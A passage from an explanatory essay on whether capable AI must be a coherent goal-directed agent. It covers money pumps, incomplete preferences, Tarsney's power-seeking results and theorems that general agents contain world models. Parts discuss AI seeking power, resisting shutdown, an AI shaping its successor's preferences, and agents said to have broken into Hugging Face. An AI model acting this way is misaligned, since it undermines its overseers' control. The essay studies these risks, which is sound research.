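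Thornley's reply is convincing as a point about prediction. If training penalises the loss of $50, it will strengthen any habit that prevents the loss, whether the agent ranks every option or remembers what it gave up. But this shows only that a capable agent could keep the gaps in its preferences, not that it will. The rule also depends on memory, so an agent that starts each task without a record of the last one, like the airline's copies, couldn't apply it across tasks.

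Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further than Thornley and suggest that his argument counts against Gustafsson's principle itself. They note that many decision theorists already deny that rationality requires completeness. On this view, it is enough that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without contradicting the preferences it has. They also report that the philosopher Steve Petersen has formalised the reply to Gustafsson, with a rule for making successive choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

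One might object that an agent that follows Thornley's rule effectively has complete preferences, since after giving up the $500 cottage, it treats the flat as better than the $550 cottage. Thornley accepts that the agent's behaviour will look complete once it has turned down enough options, but that may take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer who knows that the agent likes money can detect that its preferences are incomplete. For example, the agent might pick the cottage over the flat, later swap it for the flat at no cost, and then refuse to swap back for the cottage and an extra dollar, which an indifferent agent would accept.

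### Agents made of several agents

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes another kind of agent with gaps in its preferences. It is made up of subagents, each with its own utility function, and it accepts a trade only when the trade suits all of them. A financial market is similar. It is very hard to exploit, but its traders want different things, and the market as a whole need not have a single utility function.

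The holiday-booking agent might contain two subagents, one that likes the sea and one that likes the city. Both would rather spend less:

| | Utility for the sea-lover | Utility for the city-lover |
|---|---|---|
| A: cottage for $500 | 3 | 1 |
| A−: cottage for $550 | 2 | 0 |
| B: flat in the city | 1 | 3 |

If the agent starts with the cottage (A), the sea-lover vetoes a swap for the flat (B). If it starts with the flat, the city-lover vetoes a swap for the more expensive cottage (A−). Each subagent maximises utility, but together they have a preferential gap between the cottage and the flat, and nobody can lead them through trades from A to A−.

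Thornley points out that this caution can make the subagents miss a better deal. Suppose the second offer is the cottage for $450, which both subagents prefer to the cottage for $500. To get it, they must first accept the flat, and the sea-lover vetoes that. They keep the $500 cottage when they could have had the same one for $50 less. They would avoid this loss if they looked ahead and voted on the two swaps together.

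One of Thornley's critics argues that such groups behave more like expected utility maximisers once their members can trade over time. The sea-lover might accept the flat this year in return for the cottage next year. If the two keep making such bargains, they may settle on an exchange rate between the holidays, which would fill many of the gaps in the group's preferences. This depends on whether the members can make deals and keep them, which completeness arguments don't cover.

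### How often exploitation happens, and what it costs to prevent

Thornley's rule protects agents from money pumps, but a capable agent might not need much protection. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that being immune to money pumps is less beneficial than it seems. Somebody can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and can offer the right trades.

Someone who wants to cheat an AI also has easier methods, such as lying to it, threatening it, or trading on information it lacks. These methods work just as well on an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom.

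Bales describes three drawbacks of satisfying the axioms. The first is that developers could have spent the effort on something more useful, such as teaching the AI to understand markets. The second is that it takes computation. The third arises when an AI helps to train its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences would have to lack one of these preferences, perhaps the one for C over A. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, which the present AI would consider worse than wasting the money, because it prefers C. So an AI with inconsistent preferences may have a reason not to give its successor consistent ones.

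He also doubts that competition removes inconsistency as reliably as people suppose. Company boards still decide by majority vote, although Condorcet showed that this can produce circular preferences. Successive elected governments undo one another's policies, yet democracies survive among powerful rivals. Some research suggests that many animals conform to the axioms better than people do, perhaps because agents with a more detailed picture of the world have more preferences to keep consistent.

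Bales points out that the argument has another gap, because nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk was 10%, one in a billion or even smaller. The penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent isn't certain to lose anything, though it may seem foolish. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might choose this way.

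Despite these points, AI still faces pressure towards coherence. Bales concludes that training and competition are likely to bring AI closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations it meets often or where exploitation is a serious danger. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that a capable agent will have no exploitable preferences.

Maximizing a utility function can require a lot of computation. Suppose an agent has to make 30 yes-or-no decisions about a trip. If the value of each decision doesn't depend on the others, the agent can find the best plan with 30 comparisons. If any combination of decisions can interact, it may have to consider 2³⁰ plans, which is more than a billion. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the economist Modibo Camara, who found that agents can efficiently make fully consistent choices for some simple kinds of utility function, but not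 for a large class of others, where they have to settle for an approximation.

The agent could instead satisfy the axioms but stop trying to do well by its original standard. A booking agent that always picks the cheapest trip has consistent preferences, but it ignores almost everything the family cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that maximising expected utility isn't always the best use of limited resources. They suggest judging AI by its resource rationality, meaning how well it chooses given the time and computing power it has.

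Filling gaps in a hurry can also make an agent exploitable, which is what filling them was supposed to prevent. An agent with 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs to compare. If it decides the difficult ones quickly, it might prefer the flat to the $500 cottage and the $550 cottage to the flat. Since it already preferred the $500 cottage to the $550 one, its preferences would then be circular. Leaving the gap unfilled would have been harmless as long as the agent followed Thornley's rule.

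### Leaving gaps on purpose

If capable agents can have gaps, developers may want to build some in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a general assistant that receives a reward R(s, c), which depends on the state of the world s and on the context c, such as the user's current instruction. If the assistant cares about its total reward over time, its utility is:

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ), summed over every time step t

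Suppose an AI assistant earns 10 points a day for easy tasks and 4 for hard ones. It then has a reason to persuade its user to give it easy tasks. Making the reward depend on the instruction doesn't prevent this, because the assistant can still compare the rewards for different instructions.

One proposal is to give an AI assistant preferences that are complete only locally. The assistant would rank all the ways of carrying out a given sequence of instructions, but would have no preference between different sequences. So it would try to do a hard task well without trying to exchange it for an easy one. The idea extends Thornley's proposal for AI that neither seeks nor resists shutdown.

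This is a good reason not to treat incompleteness as a defect that developers should always remove. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to engineer such preferences at scale. Thornley and others have described a reinforcement learning method for the shutdown problem, but it may not work for changes of instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers may not need deliberate gaps in preferences at all if powerful AI systems remain limited tools that stop when they finish a task.

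### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose that every argument for the axioms succeeded, and that we knew a future AI would maximise expected utility. Shah argued in 2018 that this alone would tell us nothing about its behaviour. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the agent's next action. Whatever the agent does, we can define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise

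The agent earns 1 at every step and no other behaviour earns more, so it maximises this function perfectly.

A robot that makes ten moves, each to the left or the right, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of moves. Shah's construction supplies a utility function for each sequence, so learning that the robot maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any of them. The same construction fits a robot that only twitches, or a program that always picks the option labelled "A", though neither seems to be pursuing a goal or likely to take over the world.

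Someone who seems to have fallen for a money pump may have wanted that exact series of events. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, points out that the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris and come home. The axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome, and if outcomes can be whole histories, any observed series of choices can be interpreted as consistent.

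Shah similarly concludes that a small mistake in a powerful AI's utility function need not be catastrophic, though many people fear it would be. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, the mistake might be assigning 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. Mistakes become dangerous when they concern something broad, such as whether people's experiences have to be real, and when the agent works hard to bring about whatever the function scores highly.

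He still thinks people will probably build systems that pursue goals, and he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. In later comments he gave more weight to reinforcement learning as a way such systems might arise. But he argues that this expectation needs its own evidence, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics of consistent choice.

### When a utility function does predict something

We can predict much more about behaviour from a utility function that covers only outcomes. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up after its ten moves. If it wants to be as far to the right as possible, only one of the 1,024 sequences will do. If it wants to finish where it started, 252 will. We can also predict what it will do in a new situation, such as being pushed to the left halfway through. We can't get that prediction from Shah's function, because we have to know how the robot will respond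 before we can write the function down.

Ronny Fernandez, another alignment researcher, used this difference to answer Shah. He argued that we can model anything as maximising utility, but that this is a good way to predict only some systems. A program that predicts the twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly. One that modelled the whole world and then searched for the action that best satisfied a utility function for twitching would be much longer and no more accurate. But we can predict a chess engine better by asking what would help it win. Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising utility.

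This is close to Dennett's test for a believer and has a similar strength, because it excludes the lectern and the twitching robot. Shah objected that many people have no better way to predict their laptops than to imagine that the laptops want things, but they needn't fear that the laptops will take over. Fernandez's test based on program length avoids part of this objection, since it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows. But it is hard to use on an AI that nobody has built yet, because we would already need to know a great deal about what a system does to find the shortest program that predicts it.

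In a different reply, Grace agrees that no behaviour is logically incompatible with maximising utility, but says the argument for coherence only has to make some behaviour more likely. She also distinguishes behaviour that looks coherent from an agent that is coherent. For example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off.

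Her example of an incoherent AI is an assistant that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then $7 for a version that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes. The assistant may have wanted this series of purchases. If it instead wants its user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these differently each time, it is wasting about $52 a year by its own standards. Both the assistant and its developers would then have a reason to make its choices consistent.

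Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep much the same preferences, so she thinks pressure towards coherence is also, on the whole, pressure towards pursuing goals. For example, an AI that starts out caring inconsistently about money or clicks is very unlikely to end up valuing one precise series of twitches.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah's construction makes coherence irrelevant. But the argument applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. Grace accepts that it may not apply to a system that just tends to behave in certain ways. She also points out that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made people coherent.

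### The premise that the axioms leave out

A defender of the coherence argument raised a further objection to Shah after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Reinforcement learning usually rewards later outcomes, so it penalises strategies that keep returning to where they started. In theory an agent could value a circular history for its own sake, but training would remove that preference. On this view, the agents were able to break into Hugging Face because training had made their choices consistent enough to reach a goal.

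One reply is that this account of training is right but adds a premise. To infer from an agent's consistent choices that it pursues goals, we also need to know that it cares about how the world turns out after it acts, rather than about the acts themselves or the exact history that contains them. Training on outcomes and customers' demand for results are both reasons to expect this, but neither follows from the axioms.

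With that premise, the argument becomes much more informative. If an agent cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them, we can predict that it will find another route when somebody blocks the first. We also need some limit on which outcomes the agent values, since an agent indifferent between all outcomes could do anything. Bales suggests that researchers look for such limits in current training methods, or in a tendency for successful agents to have fairly simple goals. He adds that knowing this much about an agent's goals may be more useful than the expected utility model.

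The premise can also be partly true, so evidence that an AI cares about outcomes doesn't show that it cares about nothing else. Barrington's agent cares about outcomes but won't kill to improve them, and Grietzer's honest assistant cares about later honesty but won't lie to increase it.

### Whether goals lead to power-seeking

If an agent does care about outcomes, Omohundro's argument suggests that it will want to keep running and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Alignment researchers call this claim instrumental convergence, and many group such aims together as power-seeking.

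Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals but doubts that power is one of them. Gallow also warns against making the claim that power is useful true by definition. If "power" just means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but we have learned nothing about AI. The philosopher David Thorstad examined several theorems about power-seeking in reinforcement learning and concluded that they don't strongly support fears of catastrophe.

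Tarsney tries to define power without mentioning the agent's goals. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He then considers an agent whose utility function is random. By this he means that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, though he doubts the argument that it must do so to avoid being exploited.

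Suppose such an agent can use a website that offers holidays by the sea or in the city, or one that offers both of these and the mountains. If it likes no two destinations equally, there is a 1/3 chance that it likes the mountains best and needs the second website. Otherwise either website will do, and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the second with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Tarsney proves results for four ways of comparing power:

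| One position gives more power than another if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery the other does, and more | more likely to choose it |
| it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | almost certain to choose it |
| it offers every lottery the other does and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose it |
| it extends the other's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose it |

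The second row covers resources that help with any goal. Suppose an agent can aim for any one of three outcomes, with a 60% chance of getting it and a 20% chance of each of the others. More computing power would raise the 60% to 80% and lower each 20% to 10%. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would want this, and would take some risk to get it. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept up to a 25% chance of the worst outcome, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If it valued its second choice at 0.9, it would accept only about a 12% chance.

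Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that offer different outcomes, but the results are weaker because extra options may be useless. Suppose one booking gives a 1/2 chance of the sea, 1/3 of the city and 1/6 of the mountains. Another lets the agent choose between two lotteries, whose chances of the sea, city and mountains are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. Both lotteries make the city the most likely outcome. An agent that prefers the sea to the city will take the first booking, and one that prefers the city will take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

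Survival fits the first row fairly well. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, whereas one that survives can usually get the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney's results therefore support Omohundro's claim, and Gallow's charge of triviality is only partly fair. The results follow from simple definitions, but they also imply that an agent may take risks for power.

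Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, however, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can cover them all. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest:

| | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
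|---|---|---|
| Agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from disaster, while the demanding one wants a better chance of getting its favourite outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent we have, we can't say which position it will choose, or which gives it more power, if "power" is meant to predict that choice.

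Shah's point about histories also applies here. If an agent's outcomes are whole histories, including its own actions, then two positions it reaches by different actions have no outcomes in common. Neither offers everything the other does, so the comparisons in the first two rows never apply. Even the case for survival then assumes that the agent cares about how things turn out and not about how it got there.

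Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about whatever outcome it liked best, so nearly every expected utility maximiser would be tempted to seek it, unless its prospects were already very good or it would have to give up a lot to try. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life, he thinks the theory may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do. This fits Carlsmith's inequality, in which a small chance of success or a strong aversion to the means can outweigh a large gain.

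Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from people. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI whose goals differ from ours might be in that position, but we can't determine whether it is from a theorem about its options.

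Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, and an AI that learned a strong aversion to deceiving people or resisting shutdown might turn down power that an agent with random goals would take. He notes that if we knew nothing about an agent's motives, we would have to consider an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion to it. Developers can make a better prediction if they can learn something about the agent's motives.

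## What competence requires inside a system

Learning about an agent's motives usually requires looking inside it, but a few facts about its internal structure follow from its performance alone. A selection theorem proves that any system that performs well enough on some family of tasks must have a certain internal structure, however it was built or trained. Wentworth proposed a research programme on such theorems in 2021. They would let developers infer part of what a system contains by measuring its competence.

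Two older results come close to showing that a competent agent must have a world model, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither is enough. Savage's theorem attributes beliefs and a utility function to any agent whose choices satisfy his axioms, but those beliefs may be false. We might even attribute beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that took the same action in every state would meet that condition without representing anything.

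### A robot that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. A cleaning robot's environment might be an office building. At each moment the building is in some state s, the robot takes an action a, and the building moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ given s and a). For example, when the robot pushes the sticky kitchen door from the corridor, it gets through 30% of the time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each can be.

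They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that the robot has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as its destruction.

The robot's goals are instructions such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and on the next step turn on the dishwasher". A goal can join subgoals in a sequence or allow a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The robot's policy is goal-conditioned, meaning that it returns an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far.

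Nobody expects the robot to be perfect. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal of depth n or less:

P(the robot succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible robot succeeds)

This is a regret bound, because it limits how far the robot falls short of the best policy. If δ is 0.2 and the best robot would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem says that anyone who can query such a policy can estimate each transition probability p with an error of at most:

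√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates therefore improve as the robot makes fewer mistakes or can handle longer goals.

If success has a utility of 1 and failure has 0, the robot's expected utility is its chance of success. A robot with a small δ therefore comes close to maximising expected utility for each goal it receives, even though Richens and colleagues don't assume that its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The theorem assumes this competence, so it isn't independent evidence that capable agents become expected utility maximisers.

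### Reading a probability from the robot's choices

The proof gives a procedure for finding the probabilities. Suppose we want to know how often the kitchen door opens, but can only give the robot goals and see how it starts. We offer it a choice:

- flash its light, then get through the door on at most k of its next ten pushes; or
- beep, then get through on more than k of them.

The robot returns to the corridor after each push. It can't do both, so its first action commits it to one of them. The chances follow from the binomial distribution:

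| k | At most k successes in ten | More than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | beep |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | beep |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | beep |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | flash |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | flash |

A perfect robot changes from beeping to flashing at k = 3, so we estimate that the door opens 3 times in 10. We never have to watch the robot push the door. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

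Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, since a robot facing a door that opened 35% of the time would also change at k = 3. With 100 pushes, the robots would change at 30 and 35. Mistakes also make the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.2, the robot still has to change at k = 3, because any other choice would be too large a mistake. If δ is 0.5, it could change at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

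We would need 84 pushes, or a goal of depth 169, to guarantee an error of at most five percentage points for this door, even with a perfect robot. If the robot did only a tenth as well as the best possible one, we would need 840 pushes. So an agent that often fails must still have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough. But an agent could be very competent by this standard and still know nothing about rare events, such as an unlikely disaster. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, a perfect robot offered the choice for 100 pushes would flash even at k = 0, and we would estimate that the door never opens.

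Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With the longest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities was about 0.16 for the least experienced agents and 0.03 for the most experienced. The procedure worked fairly well even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But each agent was built to plan with an explicit world model, which the procedure couldn't access. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

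### Agents that look one step ahead

An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly on every goal of this kind without its choices containing any information about how likely each outcome is.

Suppose the robot wants to be in the kitchen after its next move, and can either push the door or ram it. It only needs to know which works more often. If they work equally often, pushing is a perfect choice whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so seeing the robot push doesn't let us rule out any probability for the door. A longer goal forces the robot to compare the door with something else, such as a certain number of successes, and that comparison reveals the probability.

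This kind of short-sightedness is extreme. Carlsmith's short-sighted agents care only about the near future, but one of them might still take a hundred steps in an afternoon. If it could do this reliably for many different goals, the theorem would apply to it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations of it. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, a robot that reacts to whatever is in front of it might still do one job very well, but it couldn't reliably achieve a wide range of goals with many steps.

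### Agents that act randomly or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. We find out whether the robot is more likely to beep or flash, instead of observing which it does. This requires δ to be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between beeping and flashing would always succeed at least half as often as the best robot, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also a little weaker. With 1,000 pushes and a δ of 0.2, the largest possible error for our door rises from about 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

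Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three successes in ten pushes" covers 176 different sequences of successes and failures. For agents that don't choose at random, he replaces such goals with a choice between only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. The chance that our door opens on the next push is 0.3, while the chance of three failures in a row is 0.7³ = 0.343 and of four is 0.7⁴ = 0.240. So a perfect robot will choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From those two choices alone, we can work out that the door opens between 27.6% and 31.8% of the time.

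Finally, Cifuentes allows for partial observability, in which the agent doesn't see everything about the state it is in. His result holds even if the agent sees nothing. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive, but explains that the goals concern what actually happens to the door, so the robot can achieve one without knowing it. After choosing whether to beep or flash, it can move at random, and with unlimited time it will eventually push the door ten times. It needs to know how often the door opens only to choose between beeping and flashing, and the rest of its "reasoning" is arithmetic.

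If the goals instead concerned what the robot observes, a blind robot could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the building. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the robot had to be quick.

### Bets on what the agent will observe

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids the blind robot problem by asking agents to predict their own observations. Each test pairs a series of actions with a set of possible observations, such as "push the door twice and see the kitchen at least once". The agent bets on whether the observations will occur, and then the actions take place. The probabilities of success on all such tests, given everything the agent has seen so far, make up what Nayebi calls the predictive state.

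He also relaxes the requirement that the agent do well on every goal. It needs only a low average regret over a chosen collection of tests. If m is the distance between a test's probability and 50%, and w is the chance that the agent makes the worse bet:

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose a test has an 80% chance of success, so m = 0.3. An agent that bets against it a fifth of the time wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of its bets, compared with 80% for the best agent, which is a regret of 15%. If an agent's regret averages 3% over tests at least this lopsided, it can make the worse bet at most 4% of the time. When the probability is close to 50%, a wrong bet barely lowers the agent's chance of winning, so low regret doesn't require the agent to know which outcome is more likely.

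These bets show which outcome the agent must treat as more likely, but not how likely it is. A perfect agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60% or 90%. To estimate this probability, Nayebi offers the agent choices between the test and lotteries with known chances. If the agent prefers the test to lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 65%, but prefers a lottery with a 75% chance to the test, the test's probability must be about 70%. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the estimate is at most twice the agent's average regret plus 1/(4K²).

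Nayebi's approach also shows that an agent with low regret must remember anything that would reverse a confident bet. Suppose the robot is in the corridor and the door looks the same as always. A push has a 90% chance of working if the robot saw the caretaker unlock the door a minute ago, but a 10% chance if it saw the caretaker lock it. A robot that remembers neither event has to bet the same way in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it will win half its bets, while a robot that remembers will win 90%. The forgetful robot's regret is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%, however well it processes what it can see now.

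Nayebi derives what he calls informational modularity from tests that fall into separate groups. If some tests concern doors and others concern the battery, an agent with low enough regret must remember what matters to each group. A single tangled memory could hold both kinds of information, so the result doesn't require separate parts for doors and batteries, as the word "modularity" suggests. The guarantee is also weak for rare tasks. If only 1% of tests concern the battery, an agent can bet badly on all of them while barely raising its average regret.

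### Remembering which world one is in

Nayebi's tests involve predictions, whereas Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study agents that have to act. An agent enters one of several environments without knowing which, and the environment stays the same until the task ends. Suppose that in two of these environments, any nearly perfect agent will probably reach the same place, where every action that is good in one environment is bad in the other. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there in a different memory state in each environment. The difference between the states has to be larger if the agent is closer to perfect or a wrong action is worse.

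They illustrate this with a small simulated maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must go to either the upper or the lower end. In half the tasks the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one. After training, an agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time. This was worse than choosing an end at random, because contradictory training often left it hesitating at the fork. Agents with some form of memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time, and an agent that was given the answer succeeded every time.

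Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict, from each agent's internal activity at the fork, whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit, the predictions were no better than chance for any agent. After the agents had entered an arm and come back, accuracy rose to at least 97% for those with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without.

The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Yamin and colleagues compare each agent with the best policy for its environment, and that policy in effect starts with information about how the controls work. No agent can quite match it in ForkWorld, because every agent has to guess on its first visit.

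Memory can matter less when time is unlimited. Cifuentes describes two places that look identical but require different actions. Without memory, an agent that always responds the same way to what it sees will never get through both, but one that acts at random eventually will. ForkWorld penalizes agents for every step and limits their time, so acting at random is a poor substitute for memory.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that someone could reconstruct the environment's local probabilities from an agent's memory if the memory contains enough information to predict the value of certain extra goals. Each of these goals measures what is likely to happen after one action, so the condition already assumes most of the conclusion. In ForkWorld, a network that predicted one type of agent's next position from that agent's memory was wrong at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always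 guessing the most common position. The improvement was smaller for the other types of agent that had to rely on memory.

### Whether the agent uses the model

People may be able to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not use that model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

Two robots could make the same choices about the kitchen door. One estimates how often the door opens and calculates which option is better. The other has a card that says "beep for 0 to 2, flash for 3 to 10". We could recover the figure of 30% from either, but nothing in the second robot predicts what the door will do. Its card had to be written, or produced by training, to suit the door, so it contains information about the door, but the robot can use that information only for the choices on the card.

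A card becomes impractical when there are many goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a real machine that could handle all of them couldn't store a separate answer for each. It would have to derive the answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This engineering argument is a good reason to expect capable general agents to use world models, but it isn't part of the proof, which requires only a small set of goals for each probability.

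Researchers need to look inside a system to find out which representations it uses. Richens and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers find a network's internal representation of something, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game, then alter that representation and check whether the network acts as if the pieces had moved. If it does, the representation helps to cause the network's choices. Such experiments can also reveal knowledge that is hard to infer from behaviour, since an agent might understand its environment well but plan badly.

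### Whether competence requires something like emotion

Nayebi claims that competence selects for internal states that function in basic ways like emotions. He proves that when an agent's tasks come from several regimes, its memory must distinguish between any two regimes in which the same test calls for opposite confident bets. He compares the resulting states to the moods and bodily drives that influence an animal's attention, learning and choices across many activities.

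The comparison has some basis. A rabbit that has just seen a fox behaves differently for a while after the fox is out of sight, so something in the rabbit must record that the danger may still be there. The theorem gives a reason why any animal or machine in the rabbit's position would need such a record.

But the record could be very simple. Suppose the office building locks its doors at night and the corridor looks the same at any hour. The robot can meet the theorem's requirement by storing one bit that means "day" or "night". The theorem doesn't imply that this bit affects the robot's attention or learning, or that it marks one regime as better for the robot than the other. Fear affects an animal's attention and learning, and marks some situations as worse for the animal than others. The proof is also a special case of the result that an agent must remember whether the caretaker locked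 the door, and few people would call that memory an emotion.

Nayebi says that his claim concerns how a system is organised and doesn't depend on any theory of emotion or subjective experience. He doesn't claim that such systems are conscious. The theorem shows that competent agents must keep track of their circumstances, which emotions also help animals do, but not that selecting for capability also selects for emotions. Language models may still have emotion-like states for other reasons, such as having learned from human writing.

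### Having a world model and having goals

All these theorems concern systems that do well on goals or tests that someone else supplies. Richens and colleagues place their result alongside two familiar methods. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal. The procedure can't explain where goals come from because it needs them as an input.

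The robot in the theorem, like a shop's agent that would restore the old database on request, needs no goal that lasts from one request to the next. An agent with a single permanent goal might need to know much less. If it only ever wanted to reach its charger, it could follow a line on the floor. The proof depends on the range of goals the agent can pursue, not on how strongly it wants any of them. So the theorem adds little to Soares's argument that hard tasks require wanting, beyond describing some of the knowledge a persistent agent would need.

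Having a world model doesn't imply having goals either, as the design of Scientist AI illustrates. Richens and colleagues point out that anyone with an accurate world model can use it to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, but the world model doesn't supply the objective.

The theorems also don't require the system to be a single agent with a sense of itself. They apply to the policy as a whole, even if its parts are in different places. Suppose the office has ten robots, each with a model of one floor, and a program that sends each request to the right robot. Together they might satisfy the regret bound, and we could then recover a model of the whole building from their behaviour, although no robot contains it. Drexler's collections of services could satisfy the bound in the same way. An agent may need to represent its own battery or position if these are part of the environment's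 state, but it can treat them like any other facts about the building.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also matters for arguments about AI risk. A robot switched off for good can't return to any other state, so permanent shutdown can't happen in the environments that Richens and colleagues study. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a capable agent must understand its own shutdown, let alone want to prevent it.

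### How much of human thought the theorems require

Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could explain how many abilities associated with human intelligence arose, including imagination and understanding other minds. They add that some of these abilities need further assumptions about the environment's structure. An agent may have a world model that contains what such an ability needs and still lack the ability.

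For one important kind of imagination, it doesn't even provide that. Miehling and colleagues singled out people's ability to imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. Nayebi proves that an agent can know exactly how likely each result of each action is and still be unable to work that out. Suppose a lamp lights half the time, whether or not a robot presses a button. In one building, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether the lamp lights. In another, the coin is also hidden, but heads means the lamp lights only if the robot presses the button, and tails means it lights only if the robot doesn't. The robot leaves the button alone and the lamp lights. If it had pressed the button, the lamp would still have lit in the first building but would have stayed dark in the second. The robot could score perfectly on all of Nayebi's tests for recovering the probabilities without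 knowing which building it was in. People often rely on knowledge of what would have happened when they feel regret or assign blame.

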